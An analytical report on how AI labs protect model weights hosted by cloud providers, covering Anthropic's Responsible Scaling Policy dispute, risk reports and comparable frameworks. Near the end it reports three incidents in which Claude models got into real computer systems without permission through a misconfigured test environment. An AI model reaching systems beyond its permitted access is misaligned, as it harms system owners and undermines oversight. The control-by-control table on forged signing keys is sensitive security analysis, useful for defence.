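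The incident is poor evidence about how well Anthropic could guard a data centre, because business software differs from the systems that hold weights. But it does show that a lab with capable security staff can still have weak suppliers. Running data centres would add suppliers of network equipment, door locks, cooling controls and the software that manages them. Anthropic Direct will rely on outside partners for much of this.

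Anthropic's detection compares well with Microsoft's in 2023, when Microsoft learned about Storm-0558 from a customer. 凤凰网 reported that Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic also disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed that they had repaired it. The comparison is a little generous to Anthropic, because the researchers intended to tell it what they had done, while Storm-0558 had strong reason to hide its activity.

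Using a smaller AI cloud company is a middle course. A lab that is a small provider's largest customer can ask for things a hyperscaler might refuse, such as machines with no other tenants, visits by the lab's own inspectors and a separate identity system. But newer providers may have less mature security, as the Atlantic Council warned, and fewer outside researchers have examined their systems.

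Confidential computing protects the weights from an intruder in the provider's software, but the lab still depends on the data centre's physical security and the people inside it. It therefore does not fully make up for a weaker host. After the physical attacks of 2025, a lab that uses attestation should choose its hosts partly by how well they guard their server rooms, which tends to favour large, established providers.

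A lab could keep its newest unreleased model and the copies saved during training at one closely guarded site, and put only released models with the cloud providers it uses to serve customers. A theft from a public cloud would then expose only models that the lab was already selling access to. The guarded site would also need far less outgoing traffic than a public service, so the lab could limit that traffic much more tightly.

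### One provider or several

Using several providers protects a lab against outages, price rises and the loss of a contract. It does not protect the weights from theft in the same way, because a thief needs only one complete copy.

If each provider had a 2% chance per year of an intrusion that exposed the weights, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the risks were independent, using three providers instead of one would raise the annual chance of at least one exposing the weights from 2% to 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. If the third provider had an 8% chance instead, the total would be about 11.6%, and most of it would come from that provider.

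Providers use much of the same hardware and software, including Nvidia's, so the risks are not fully independent. The true total is therefore somewhat lower than the calculated one.

A lab can put different models with different providers, so that one intrusion does not expose them all. Splitting each model across providers would also reduce the risk, but this is impractical for a busy service because the chips that run a model exchange data constantly and need to be close together.

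A lab with spare capacity at a second provider can also leave the first if it gives a doubtful explanation of how a signing key went missing. The lab can withdraw its decryption key from that provider, shut down the programs running there, and wait for a better answer. A lab that depends on a single host may have to accept the explanation because it has nowhere else to run its models. To keep the option to move without adding much risk, a lab could store only encrypted weights at the second provider and release the key there when it needs to move.

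## How AI companies treat cloud providers in their security commitments

Several AI companies have published policies on which attackers they intend to stop from stealing their model weights. Cloud providers are hard to classify in these policies because AI labs rely on them as suppliers and often compete with them. In November 2025, a dispute broke out over how Anthropic's policy treated them.

### The charge that Anthropic was breaking its own policy

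Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protection for more dangerous models. Its ASL-3 standard covers, among others, models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) names Claude Opus 4 as the first model the company released under this standard.

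Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force at the time of the dispute. In it, Anthropic committed to making ASL-3 models "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state-backed programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic excluded state-backed programmes that specifically target it, as well as about ten other groups with the resources of a state. A footnote also excluded "sophisticated" insiders.

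In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka applied his view that weights are at most as secure as their hosts to this policy. His argument had four premises:

1. The policy covers corporate espionage teams, which includes any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. Claude's weights run in those companies' ordinary data centres, without the extra precautions of high-security government clouds.
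3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably in breach of its security commitments. Anthropic had promised to restrict the release and further development of its models if it could not show that it met the standard, and to delete the weights as a last resort. Habryka did not ask for any of these measures. He did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless, and mainly wanted its written policy to match its practice.

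Anthropic has since confirmed part of the second premise. Its February 2026 Risk Report listed Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both ASL-3 models, as available through all three companies' cloud services. Only the versions for national security customers run in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. The list does not describe how the weights are protected in the ordinary data centres. Habryka based the fourth premise largely on Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs about confidential computing. He took its recommendations as a sign that the data centres Anthropic used did not yet fully follow them. This inference is reasonable, but it is not evidence about any particular machine.

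### Anthropic's two replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it ran its models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss specific partnerships.

Habryka asked whether this meant that a provider could not extract the weights even with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered that the May 2025 policy change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. Clinton's assurance of equal protection was therefore not a claim that Anthropic could withstand a provider's management.

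Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said outright that the threat Habryka described was outside the policy's scope. He doubted that the three companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. Habryka thought there was about a 50% chance that at least one of them had a team able to do it. He compared such a theft to Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which a large company took an enormous legal risk for a smaller reward. Neither offered evidence about the three companies themselves.

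For models of that capability, Karnofsky was mainly concerned about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and he thought stopping most opportunistic attackers was enough. This fits Anthropic's reason for excluding the strongest attackers, that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. Microsoft, for example, would not become much more likely to build a biological weapon if it stole Claude. But the same reasoning applies to most corporate espionage teams, and Anthropic had listed those among the attackers it would stop.

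### Who counts as an insider

The two sides disagreed most about the word "insider". The footnote to version 2.2 defines a basic insider as one with no access to systems that process model weights, and a sophisticated insider as one who has permanent access or can request it for a limited time. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders only, and did not specify whether an insider had to work for Anthropic.

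Karnofsky thought people at partner companies could count as insiders. He pointed to a CISA definition of insider threats and argued that people with authorised access pose a similar problem whoever employs them. Habryka thought "insiders" meant Anthropic's employees and at most its contractors. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people from the company's promise, when readers of the policy would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he did not believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

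That reply exposed a second ambiguity. A technician who maintains a server running Claude has access to a system that processes weights, but is not authorised to handle the weights. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to weights, and that he had asked around but did not know why the footnote was worded differently. Habryka then argued that executives and technicians without this authorisation must count as ordinary outside attackers, whom the policy did cover.

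| Person | Habryka's reading | Karnofsky's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer who can request access to the weights | Sophisticated insider, excluded | Sophisticated insider, excluded |
| Provider's employee with authorised access to the weights | Outsider, covered | Sophisticated insider, excluded |
| Provider's employee who can reach the machines but has no authorised access to the weights | Outsider, covered | Apparently not a sophisticated insider; he guessed that theft would be quite difficult |

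The text fits Habryka's reading better. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees" and, in explaining the exclusion, referred to the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model. A participant in the discussion searched RAND's study of model weights, which the policy cites as guidance, and found that its passages on insider threats almost always mention only employees. Karnofsky's reading is closer to how security specialists often use the term, since a contractor with a badge and a login can do as much damage as an employee.

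Habryka's reading of the word is stronger than his claim that Anthropic broke its commitment. Anthropic promised protection against "most attackers", so some could succeed without the promise being broken, and nobody has shown publicly that a provider's team could take Claude's weights. Karnofsky, however, was not personally confident that such a team would fail. Defences such as Amazon's Nitro design make the theft harder, but physical attacks that researchers published in 2025 make it more plausible.

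Habryka suggested, in order of preference, that Anthropic explicitly exempt the major computing providers, choose a word other than "insider", or at least define the word. Karnofsky said he would argue for clarifying or revising the next version.

### Where a breached provider fits

Most of this exchange was about a provider whose management turns against its customer. An intrusion like Storm-0558's would raise different questions under the policy.

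Suppose a state-backed group stole a provider's signing key and used it to forge tokens for Anthropic's storage. If the group was targeting Anthropic, version 2.2 of the policy excluded the attack. If it used the key against many customers and found the weights by chance, the attack might count as broad and untargeted. But Anthropic defined such techniques as not involving novel attack chains, and Storm-0558's method was novel in 2023, so Anthropic had probably made no promise about an intrusion like that one. The policy would have covered the same theft by a criminal gang that had bought the key, because Anthropic sorted attacks by who carried them out.

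Habryka raised the possibility of a breached provider only in a postscript. Anthropic had just announced that Microsoft would host Claude, and he guessed that many attackers weaker than a nation state could now get the weights. His only support was that he understood Microsoft's data centres to be generally known as much less secure than Google's or Amazon's, and that Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had expressed concern. He cited no incident and stressed that he was not confident.

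The Cyber Safety Review Board's findings about Microsoft would have given him better evidence, though for a narrower claim. They concern Microsoft's identity systems, not the security of its buildings, and they do not show that a criminal gang could have exploited the same weaknesses. Only one of Anthropic's replies, Clinton's statement about equal protection, addresses the postscript, and outsiders cannot check it.

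### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Three months later, Anthropic rewrote the policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separated what the company would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic explained that it could not commit to the industry-wide measures alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, keeps the same approach to the theft of weights.

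| Subject | Version 2.2 | Versions 3.0 and 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | A list of groups covered and excluded | No list in the policy |
| Models on a partner's systems | Anthropic must document how they meet the standard | No equivalent clause |
| Insiders | Sophisticated and state-compromised insiders excluded | The industry should contain even the most privileged insiders once AI can automate key research |
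| Rival companies | Corporate espionage teams covered | Companies under a credible safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights |

The clause about partners' systems was the closest the old policy came to a rule about cloud providers. It required Anthropic to document how it met the standard on those systems, but not to publish the documentation. Removing the clause does not necessarily weaken protection, because the executive in charge of the policy still reviews major contracts such as deployment partnerships. But critics like Habryka can no longer cite a specific promise. Karnofsky had said during the dispute that including so much detail in the policy was probably a mistake, and Anthropic later described its earlier lists of required controls as "overly rigid".

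The clause about rival companies resembles the exemption that Habryka had proposed, but it would excuse a lab from defending its weights against Google and Microsoft only if they were subject to a credible industry-wide safety regime. Anthropic presented such a regime as one that governments or independent bodies would still have to create. It could reduce the risk from a hostile provider, but a provider that complied fully could still lose a signing key.

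For models that can automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic recommends that the industry aim for roughly RAND's security level 4. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed this and the recommendation to guard against insiders, including the chief executive. But RAND thought level 4 was probably not feasible in an ordinary cloud service. If that is still true, Anthropic's advice implies that labs should not keep such models in the kind of hosting they mostly use today. Anthropic has not committed to following the advice unilaterally.

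### Anthropic's risk reports

Since February 2026, Anthropic has described its actual defences in periodic Risk Reports. It committed to keep its practices consistent with these descriptions or to report noteworthy changes, so outsiders now have to look in the reports for its position on cloud providers.

In the February report, Anthropic named "cloud infrastructure compromise" as one of six kinds of attack it considers, alongside supply-chain and physical attacks. It still excluded sophisticated insiders, without specifying whether a provider's staff could be insiders, but it gave a different reason for the exclusion. In May 2025 it had argued that the dangers of ASL-3 models did not warrant protection against such people. In February it wrote that stopping them, or nation states with novel attacks, would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". The newer explanation is more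 useful for judging the risk because it shows that the protection is missing and that Anthropic would need to do more to provide it.

The report lists ten security controls, most of which are well suited to stopping a thief who has an employee's password. The table below shows how six of them would fare against a thief who had a provider's signing key instead, judging by how Storm-0558's forged tokens worked.

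| Control | Thief with an employee's stolen login | Thief with the provider's signing key |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security keys | Stop most attempts to phish the login | No effect, because the thief never logs in |
| Hourly logins for privileged accounts | The stolen session soon expires | Little effect, because the thief can write a new token |
| Approval by a second employee | The thief also has to deceive or impersonate a colleague | Helps only if the thief cannot forge the approval as well |
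| Requests accepted only from approved networks | The login is useless on the thief's own machines | The same, as long as the provider's software enforces the rule |
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow down the copying | Slow down only traffic that crosses the limited network |
| Central logs with automatic alerts | May reveal unusual behaviour | May reveal unusual behaviour under a real employee's name |

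The rule about approved networks is the most promising of these. Anthropic said it was meant to make stolen tokens useless from an attacker's own infrastructure, and Storm-0558 sent its forged tokens from servers outside its victims' networks.

Decoys might also help. Anthropic's October 2024 plans, which it called non-binding, included planting fake model weights to attract intruders (Anthropic, 2026). Opening one could expose a thief with a forged token, provided the storage service logged the access and someone outside the provider received the alert. The other cloud measures in those plans mainly aimed to prevent mistakes in Anthropic's own settings.

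Anthropic was more direct about providers in its second report, published in August 2026. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review, the company expects its weights to become harder to protect for three reasons:

- It is adding computing capacity at providers whose security is unevenly mature, which gives attackers more places to try.
- Attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences.
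- Anthropic is closing other ways to extract or misuse its models, which makes stealing the weights more attractive.

The first reason is an admission that the choice of provider affects the security of the weights. It also appears to conflict with Clinton's statement that the same protections apply everywhere. Both can be true if Anthropic applies the same controls at every provider but the providers' own systems differ in quality. For example, requiring two employees to approve every request for a lab's weights at each host would not make a new host's identity system as well tested as Google's.

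rud.is also reported that Anthropic acknowledged falling short of security against sophisticated insiders and nation states with novel attacks, and said that no other leading developer had achieved it. Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. There is a good reason to keep such details from attackers, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the controls that matter most against a breached provider have known gaps.

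An external reviewer with the full text could judge this. Under version 3.0, Anthropic requires an outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and omits information that matters to the overall risk. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request one in other cases.

The August report also describes a failure at a different kind of supplier. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. They could use models including the restricted Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but nobody reached the weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but as with Storm-0558, the quick response came after the intruders had already had ample time.

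### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

Anthropic chose to do this, although its policy did not require it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 replaced that general commitment with narrower ones that depend on what competitors do. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought it appropriate.

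The delay signals more commitment than a written policy, because Anthropic loses time to its competitors. It probably does little to reduce the risk from cloud providers. Nobody can steal a model that does not exist yet, but Claude's current weights stay where they are. Six weeks is enough to tighten access rules or move some decryption keys out of a provider's reach, but not to rebuild a provider's identity system, which took Microsoft years.

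Anthropic also had other security problems to work on. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems without permission. The models reached the internet because another company's test environment was misconfigured. Better protection for stored weights would not have prevented these incidents, because the danger came from what the models did.

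### Other developers and the Board's report

Other leading developers published comparable policies in 2025. These mostly describe how strong an attacker the company aims to withstand, with much less about who owns the machines.

- **OpenAI:** The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires security controls for models with high capabilities, including layered defences, restricted access, checks on the supply chain and independent audits. A cloud provider would fall under the supply chain.
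- **Google DeepMind:** The Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 recommends RAND's levels 2 to 4, depending on what a model can do.
- **Microsoft:** The Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 aims to protect high-risk models from most cybercrime groups and from insiders, with stricter measures for critical-risk models.
- **Meta:** The Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 limits access to the most dangerous models to a small number of experts. It calls for protection against theft as far as this is technically feasible and commercially practicable.
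- **xAI:** The Risk Management Framework of August 2025 sets the standard at preventing theft by a motivated attacker that is not a state.

Companies often revise these policies. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. As worded in 2025, xAI's standard would not have covered Storm-0558, a state-backed group, and Microsoft's standard for high-risk models probably would not have either.

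Google and Microsoft can host their own models, so neither has to worry much about a cloud provider acting against it. They are still exposed to breaches of their own clouds. A stolen key that gave wider access than the one Storm-0558 used could threaten Microsoft's own models. But both companies have internal access to evidence about their clouds' security. Google's AI researchers can ask its cloud engineers how old a signing key is, while Anthropic has to obtain that information through a contract.

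Anthropic did not cite the Board's report in version 2.2 or 3.0 of its policy. Version 2.2 did cite RAND's study, which discusses Storm-0558, so the policy's link to the case is only indirect. That version also cited joint guidance on AI security from CISA, the National Security Agency and allied governments.

Brad Smith made the clearest public commitment to the Board's recommendations when he testified to Congress for Microsoft. He was speaking for the company as a cloud provider, and the weights it hosts for Anthropic and OpenAI are better protected to the extent that Microsoft has kept that commitment.
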